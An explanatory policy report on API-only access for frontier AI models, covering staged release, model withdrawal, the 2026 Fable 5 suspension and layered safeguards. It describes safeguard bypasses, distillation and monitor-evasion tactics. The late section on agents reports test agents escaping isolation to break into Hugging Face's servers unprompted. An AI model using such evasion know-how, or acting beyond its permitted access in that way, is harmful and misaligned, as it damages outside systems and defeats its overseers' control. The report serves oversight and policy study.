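# API-only access as a condition for deploying frontier AI models: what it contains and what it does not

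## What API-only access is and what it is meant to contain

With API-only access, a developer keeps an artificial intelligence model on servers it controls. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they never receive the model itself. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of rules by which one piece of software calls on another. A developer may choose this arrangement to protect its business, to limit harm, or both, and a regulator could make it a condition of deploying a powerful model. The purpose of such a condition is containment, which means keeping a capability from people who have no permission to hold or use it.

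### One request, from the user to the server and back

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers become useful. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan for combining those numbers) and enough hardware can run the model. The weights are stored as data that can fit on ordinary devices. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, needs 405 gigabytes of memory at one level of numerical precision and at least 810 at a higher one, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), so its weights could fit on an ordinary portable hard drive.

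Running a model on an input is called inference. Suppose a law firm uses a hosted model to summarise a contract. The firm's software sends the provider the contract's text and a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider's server checks the key and counts the request against the account's limit. A filter may screen the text for forbidden requests. The server then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts them into numbers, and combines these with the model's weights through many multiplications and additions. This produces a score for every token that could come next. The server picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. A second filter may check the summary before the server returns it to the firm, and the provider may log the exchange.

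The law firm has received only a few paragraphs of text. The weights, the filters and the log all stayed on the server. Many providers also withhold the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer, or share only a summary of it. Some APIs, however, also return the scores behind each token, and Solaiman and colleagues count theft of information about a model among the attacks an API can make possible.

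With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run every step on their own machine, where no filter runs unless they install one and no log reaches the developer. "Open-weight" does not mean "open source", since most such releases leave out the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and some come with restrictive licences. Licences are hard to enforce against someone who already has the file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

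People who download a large model's weights still need hardware to run it. For Llama 3.1 405B, Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $200,000 before the cost of servers, although renting machines from a cloud company lowers this threshold. People can use a hosted model through a chat window in a browser without any such hardware. A hosted model may therefore reach far more people than downloadable weights do, including more people with bad intentions and little technical skill. The API-only condition keeps the weights from users but does not limit how many people use the model.

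### Structured access

The theory behind the condition comes largely from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). AI researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", that is, which models, code and findings to share and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this debate too narrow because a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

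Shevlane argues against relying on selective disclosure for AI models. Someone sharing facts, such as medical records, can reveal some and conceal others. A model is more like a set of instructions with many applications, and Shevlane saw no "sweet spot" at which a recipient knows enough for the good applications but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete model. With any disclosure, the giver also cannot take the information back, and recipients can pass it on.

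Structured access uses two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from bypassing those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI chose this approach partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about uses such as mass disinformation. It sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade and those it judged case by case, and it could monitor for violations and cut off violators' access.

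In principle, a developer could build such controls into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane describes attempts to encrypt weights, or to make a model so sensitive to changes that retraining ruins it, but he considers this very difficult and treats cloud hosting as the standard case.

API-only access is a weaker requirement than structured access because it only restricts where the weights are held. This allows the provider to control how the model is used but doesn't require it to. A provider that sold anonymous, unmonitored access to a hosted model would meet the API-only condition while ignoring the use controls that make up half of Shevlane's scheme.

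Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. Part of his reply was that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but doesn't give them a say in the common rules for its use. He argued that sharing that kind of power would require governments or independent bodies to take part in decisions about access. This somewhat weakens the claim that open publication is democratic in itself. It does little to reassure anyone about an API whose owner is accountable to nobody, and Shevlane did not claim that it did.

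### The ladder of access

Between a secret model and a public one there are several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and observed that openness makes outside research and auditing easier while making risks harder to control. In the same year Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. For the purposes of an API-only rule, the rungs that matter are these:

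| Rung | Where the weights are | What outsiders can do | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer's servers | Nothing | There is none to end |
| Vetted partners | Developer's servers | Selected organisations send requests | Developer closes the account |
| Public API | Developer's servers | Anyone who accepts the terms sends requests; some services offer retraining | Developer closes the account or withdraws the model |
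| Cloud-partner hosting | A cloud company's servers, under contract | Customers of the cloud company send requests | Developer and cloud company act together |
| Gated download | Approved recipients' machines | Recipients run, study and alter the model | Permission lapses, but copies remain |
| Open publication | Anyone's machines | Anyone runs, alters and shares the model | Websites remove the file, but copies remain |

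An API-only rule does not allow even gated downloads of a model's weights. It usually allows hosting by a cloud partner, although the weights are then stored in another company's data centre. Whether the developer still controls them depends on the contract and on how the law defines a release.

Opinions differ most on gated download. Özcan and colleagues want to keep it available for models that are too risky to publish but useful to science, with credentialed researchers applying for copies as they now do for sensitive biomedical data. Solaiman grants that gating creates a barrier but considers it technically unreliable, since researchers share things within their circles without the developer seeing. The barrier may be enough when a leak would be merely regrettable, but Solaiman's doubt weighs more heavily when a single leaked copy would be a disaster, because one careless recipient can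 leak the model however carefully the others were chosen.

A developer can give different users different levels of access to the same model. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, use the term "access regime" for the whole set of permissions that a developer grants. Their example is a company that gives the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers retrain the model through an API, and offers the public a chat window. Under a strict API-only rule, giving the institute the weights would require an exemption.

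The later work by Solaiman and colleagues separates release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. Access depends on computing resources, ease of use and how well the system serves a given purpose, such as working in a particular language. The distinction matters for an API-only rule because a published large model is accessible only to those who can pay to run it, while a well-designed hosted service can spread a capability widely without any release.

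### The condition in staged authorisation

Proposals for staged authorisation treat levels of access as a sequence. At the API-only stage, a model may be used, but its weights must stay under the developer's control. Whether the weights may be released later depends on what is learned during this stage. The argument for this order is that a developer can move from an API to publishing the weights at any time but cannot undo publication, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies.

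Versions of the idea have circulated for some years. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, set out options in *Policy Approaches* that included outright prohibitions on distributing weights, limits on access through APIs, and a mandatory staged release in which access widens as the developer evaluates the effects. It also quotes a public comment by Anthony Barrett that states the condition almost in full. He says developers should withhold the weights until a period of structured access has passed without substantial harm and they have enough confidence in how they manage the risks. Developers have adopted similar reasoning. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes models, describes stages such as monitored API access, hosted retraining and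 early access for vetted defenders. Access widens at each stage only if the evidence supports it.

A regulator cannot conclude from a lack of incidents alone that a model is ready for the next stage of release. A year without incidents on an API is evidence about a model with its safeguards in place and its provider monitoring its use. People can remove those safeguards once the model is published, which is why Bengio and colleagues call for additional testing before any open release. Letting customers retrain the model on the provider's servers gives some evidence of how it behaves after they alter it, but the provider is still monitoring its use.

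In a staged release, the limits on access also have to hold until the developer moves to the next stage. In 2022 Stability AI began to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that most earlier schemes let the developer choose the access tier, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead. *Check Before Launch* (2026), from the Washington think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting before any public release. It cites the US directive of June 2026 that in effect suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 as an example of ad hoc government action. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports a poll in which AI experts split over whether to ban even those future open-source models that could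 help create weapons of mass destruction.

### Five questions about containment

"Containment" runs together several things that an API-only rule affects to very different degrees, and it helps to ask about them separately.

An API-only rule ensures that a provider decides who can use the model, but it does not specify who should get access. Anyone who passes or evades the provider's checks can use the model's capabilities without having the weights.

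The usual way to alter a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that its weights change. Anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune a downloaded model, but customers can fine-tune a hosted one only if the provider sells that service, as some do. Solaiman and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even when the weights stay closed, and even when the customer means no harm.

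Distillation is a way to copy what a model does by training another model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. An API delivers those outputs, so hosting a model cannot by itself rule out copying. Shevlane noted the problem in 2022 and suggested quotas on the number of requests, which slow copying but also hinder honest customers with heavy workloads.

API-only access bars the developer from releasing the model's weights, but it does not stop someone from stealing them. Preventing theft depends on how secure the servers are and how many people can access the weights. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that a company could reduce that number by having its own researchers run their experiments through an API, so that fewer of them need direct access to the weights.

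The provider of a hosted model can end access by closing an account or shutting down the service. If a model has been published, the sites that host the file can take it down, which deters casual users, but determined ones look for another copy. Even a complete shutdown of a hosted model stops only future requests. Users keep whatever they have already learned from the model and anything they have trained on its answers.

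## Withdrawing and patching a hosted model

Many people who favour hosting value it above all because the provider can change or withdraw a model after launch. They argue that testing before launch cannot find every danger. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why a developer may discover a serious danger only once people are using a model. Tests may miss the danger because they are still immature and cannot reproduce every system the model will interact with or every way people will misuse it. The danger may also arise only after launch, when users find ways to get more out of the model, for instance by connecting it to other software. O'Brien and colleagues restrict their proposals to models behind an interface because they consider the same measures largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

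### From detecting a problem to withdrawing the model

Before a provider can withdraw or patch a model, someone has to notice the problem. A provider can run automatic checks on requests and answers, keep testing the model after launch, and collect reports from users, outside researchers and the press. It can also use its logs to see how a suspicious customer has used the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, required customers of its model Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy really hurts its standing with customers, but defends it as a way to study attempts to get around the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can still test its own copy and follow press reports, but it cannot see what people do with their copies.

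If the problem is a particular kind of request, the provider can add a filter or retrain an existing one. These filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer looks dangerous. A new classifier applies to every user as soon as the provider installs it on the server, without changing the main model. It usually also blocks some harmless requests. People who run their own copy of a model can leave the filter out. The provider can also retrain the model to refuse, which takes longer, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. An open-weight developer can publish a retrained model too, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it.

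When a feature of the service causes a problem, the provider can switch off web browsing, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, or limit how many requests each user may send per hour. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit after feedback from users. The higher limit makes it practical to run agents, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. A political group then uses agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few customers with critical needs, such as emergency services. With a downloaded model, only the user's hardware limits the number of requests.

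If an update caused the problem, the provider can restore the previous version for everyone, although this does not fix faults that both versions share. An open-weight developer can only advise users to go back to an earlier version.

When one customer is responsible for a problem, the provider can suspend that account without interrupting service for others. It can also cut off everyone except customers on an approved list. Both steps depend on the provider's identity checks to tell customers apart. Neither stops someone who has a downloaded copy of the model, because they can run it without an account.

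Providers withdraw a model when they cannot isolate a danger or do not yet understand it. O'Brien and colleagues list several degrees of shutdown. The developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review approves. Deleting the developer's copy of an open-weight model would not affect other people's copies.

A provider can combine these measures, for example by using a quick, partial one while it prepares a more thorough repair. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the measures require continuous logging and thresholds for action. Without agreed thresholds, a company has to judge how serious a problem is while deciding whether to lose money by acting on it.

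### A rollback and routine retirements

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

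ChatGPT's users did not have to install anything or even know that the model had changed. If OpenAI had published the update as a file, it could have published a better one a few days later, but everyone running the first file would have had to choose to replace it.

Providers also withdraw models routinely. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It can also retire models sooner for safety or legal compliance. In April 2026, it announced that the original GPT-4 and several later models would shut down on 23 October. Versions of GPT-4 that customers had fine-tuned will shut down on the same day. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its official retirement by arranging dedicated capacity.

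These retirements matter for containment because a developer's safeguards tend to improve over time, while its old models keep the weaknesses they launched with. Published models accumulate because a developer can't withdraw them as it can hosted ones.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Both examples began with the provider's own decision. In June 2026 the US government forced a provider to act. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

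On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards meant to stop users from reaching those abilities. Late on 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that it had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

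Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model is legally an export, but Anthropic complied.

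In principle, Americans could have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

The Commerce Department removed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 through this exemption. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable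 5 was publicly available again from 1 July.

The episode showed that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company cut them all off in an evening. But the government had ordered a restriction on only one group of users, and Anthropic could carry it out only by cutting off everyone.

### Two accounts of the bypass

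The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the White House's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said that the administration had imposed the control reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He rejected the company's claim that the bypass was minor because he thought it could let someone operate a cyberweapon.

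Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company examined a report that it believed was the basis of the order and found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also pointed out that no tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of the model's forbidden abilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later added that in one case the model had written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

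The public evidence supports Anthropic's narrow claim that these particular results were not very dangerous, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the research report, which Anthropic had shared with her. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong before and after the repair. This evidence does not settle whether officials could reasonably fear that the same technique would do more than the report showed. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its security concern.

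There may have been another motive. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time in the company's own tests. When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The company accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. In the days after the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions.

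From the start, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters broad enough to block many requests that were probably harmless. This left a safety margin, so a user who got past a filter would usually reach only those requests and not the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within this margin. If that is right, the government forced the model's withdrawal because of a failure in a part of its defences that Anthropic had added as a precaution. A regulator who treats every bypass alike would then give developers a reason to narrow their filters to the worst cases, so that they had fewer minor failures to report.

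The government also attached conditions. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

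Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could learn of it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides agreed that someone had found a bypass but had no shared standard for deciding whether it justified a recall. Because Amazon and Anthropic would be helping to write a standard that regulators might use to judge their products, a regulator would have reason to check it independently.

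### What withdrawal leaves in place

Fable 5 was open to the public for three days before the suspension, and users kept whatever it had written for them. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen and then circulates the design. Closing the account can stop that person from using the model to design another, but it doesn't remove the design already in circulation. If a China-linked group had in fact used Mythos to train a student model, or stolen a copy of the weights, the June suspension would have come too late to affect either.

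Revoking access protects least against misuse that needs only one success. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails needs a steady supply of them and loses most of the benefit when the provider closes the account, but someone who needs one answer to a technical question may lose nothing.

The provider must also find the problem before it can act. OpenAI's standard tests of the new GPT-4o version had looked good, and a small group of trial users had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It noticed the fault within days because the behaviour was obvious in ordinary conversations. A careful attacker is harder to spot. O'Brien and colleagues note that patient attackers can space out their activity so that no single step looks connected to the others, and that monitoring staff who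 receive too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with government and private testers, but the report that led to the suspension came from Amazon's researchers.

A company may also be unable to patch its hosted model fast enough. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to produce bypasses for a different company's hosted model faster than that company can block them. The company eventually withdraws its model altogether. This hypothetical scenario illustrates how the security of a hosted model can depend partly on which other models are freely available.

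### Dependence and cloud partners

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it, and they worry that companies will be more reluctant to withdraw models as customers come to rely on them. A sudden shutdown can break customers' products and lead those customers to switch to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Fable 5 was on the market only a short time, but one of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, still went to court to overturn the government's directive.

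Planning can reduce the disruption from withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that customers in critical fields agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit emergency restrictions, so that a company isn't pressured to bring back a dangerous model because it guaranteed uninterrupted service. Competition is harder to plan for, because a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose business to one that leaves a similar model running. O'Brien and colleagues think regulation or common industry standards may have to correct for this.

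A developer may also depend on others to complete a withdrawal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud platforms. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it came back to Anthropic's own services before the cloud platforms. A similar delay in taking a model down would be more serious. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep a record of who hosts each model and who holds its weights, and to involve those companies in their emergency plans. Cloud companies may also be able to cut off computing power if the developer fails to act.

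### Who may order a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues want a system in which shutdowns happen when they are needed "but otherwise do not happen". Most of their advice is about making sure that needed shutdowns happen, because they expect companies to be too slow to act. The events of June 2026 drew attention to the other aim, avoiding unnecessary shutdowns.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis of the order plausible but criticises how the government used it. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter under export law, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. The letter set no standard that other developers could follow, and it relied on technical facts that the two sides disputed. It also came during a longer dispute between the government and Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop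 using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon later declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that it was connected with these disputes, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

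There is a case for the government's wariness. Anthropic had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, and some observers quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the company could hardly complain when officials believed it. Anthropic also did not object to the government having the power to block a model. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. He also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

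Four members of Congress asked Lutnick about many of the details that such measures would have to cover. Their letter of 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem. It also asked who could decide to restore access, and by what criteria. A law that made API-only access a condition of deployment could answer these questions in advance. If it didn't, it would keep it possible to shut models down by order without limiting the grounds for such an order.

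Customers outside the United States have the further worry that a foreign government, in whose decisions they have no vote, can order the shutdown. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers also used the phrase "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such interventions will encourage other countries to rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Some of the national projects it mentions were already under way before June, so they are weak evidence of this order's effect. Still, a government or company that fears losing a hosted model overnight has good reason to prefer a somewhat weaker one that it can keep on its own machines, where no developer or regulator can withdraw it.

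## Harm done through the interface

People can do harm with a hosted model without having its weights. The model can return a fraudulent email or malicious code as an ordinary answer. Hosted agents can also use tools such as a web browser or code interpreter to affect computers outside the provider's systems. To prevent such harm, the provider relies on a series of safeguards, each of which works with only part of the relevant information.

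### One request and five checks

Suppose a user asks a hosted agent to examine a company's network for weaknesses. Security firms routinely do this for clients, and criminals do it before a break-in. The provider first screens the request. On two of its recent models, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request and on everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. The classifiers can detect dangerous material that the user never typed, but they cannot determine whether the company agreed to the examination or what the user has asked of other providers.

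If the request passes, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse some requests. The model can take the earlier conversation into account, but it usually can't check what users say about themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that a reworded request may still succeed because the model keeps its underlying abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's own tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, refused 91.5% of these requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the other safeguards have to deal with the rest.

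The provider then screens the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Some older filters check the answer without the question, so they can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that checks both. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt as in the older design. A later version added a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on that version, no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. Experts had found such methods against an intermediate version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

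Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known bypass techniques to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They expect attackers to find techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

The provider usually cannot tell what a user does with an answer, but it may keep a log of the exchange. Investigators can use logs to find patterns across weeks of conversations that no filter would catch in a single exchange. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems, but they are slow, and many customers do not want strangers to read their conversations.

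Finally, the provider can act against the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. A provider can also keep a suspicious account open under stricter rules. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk.

### Why most alarms are false

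Harmful requests are rare, which makes them hard to pick out even with a good detector. In an example with invented numbers, a provider receives one billion requests a day, and one in a million is harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 950 | 50 |
| 999,999,000 harmless | about 1 million | about 999 million |

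Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a reviewer could check 500 alarms a day, the provider would need about 2,000 reviewers to find the 950 harmful requests, and would still miss the other 50. To have no more false alarms than true ones, it would need a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless request in a million. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more harmful requests through.

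How much false alarms matter depends on how the provider responds to them. Customers may tolerate a service that wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, but they would not tolerate one that closed an account after every alarm.

The rates in this example are close to real ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's ordinary traffic, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. At a billion requests a day, those rates would mean 500,000 flags and 3.8 million refusals. To save computation, the system runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate check. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computing costs. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model decides whether the user may see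 the answer.

An average rate can hide a heavy burden on particular groups of users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* relays Anthropic's statement that Fable 5, with its deliberately broad filters, passed requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. A virologist or security engineer may find such a service nearly useless for work that most customers never attempt.

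Providers can pick out attackers more reliably by counting alarms per account. Suppose that the billion requests come from ten million honest users who each send a hundred a day, plus a few attackers. If false alarms fell at random, only about 1,500 honest users would trigger three or more in a day, while an attacker who sent ten harmful requests would almost certainly do so. But false alarms aren't random, since the virologist will trigger them repeatedly, and an attacker can divide the requests among several accounts.

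### Misuse by customers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its tool for programming with an AI agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

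The attackers needed only access to the hosted service. Trained refusals did not stop them, and Anthropic discovered the campaign only after it had begun. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These details come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both that its models are capable and that it catches people who misuse them.

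The company's later findings suggest the campaign was not isolated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals seeking ransoms broke into companies, including an airline, where they reached systems with tens of millions of passenger records. According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, now uses the method it saw in the 2025 campaign.

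Only one of these cases involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models, and in that case someone was copying a model's abilities. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those models, which may be part of the explanation. But Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by the end of the period, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common misuse is.

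### Agents that reached outside systems

A hosted model can also do damage when no user intends any. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had directed them to do this, and they were mainly looking for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* puts the number of agents involved at roughly 700.

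The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was limited to internal use, the most restricted level of access. In its account, OpenAI does not report that anyone copied or published the weights. The company could have complied fully with an API-only rule and still had the same accident.

For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the classifiers that protect the public service, so that it could measure the most the models could do. It also was not running its monitor for reasoning traces on these tests. The company now estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test it designed afterwards, the instructions and software of the public service made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI already knew what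 to look for when it produced both results, so they are weaker evidence than a warning at the time would have been. But they are still a reason not to assume that the models would have behaved the same way for ordinary customers.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic, Google and Meta have each acknowledged that their models reached real computer systems without authorisation during tests, which the companies blamed on test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. OpenAI's own review extended beyond Hugging Face. By late September, according to Tom's Guide, the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites.

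### Control of copies and control of conduct

Hosting lets a developer control who has copies of a model, but the model's behavior depends on its training, the safeguards around it and the tools it can use. If a model can only return text, a person has to act on that text before anything happens outside the conversation, whereas an agent with internet access and permission to run code can act directly.

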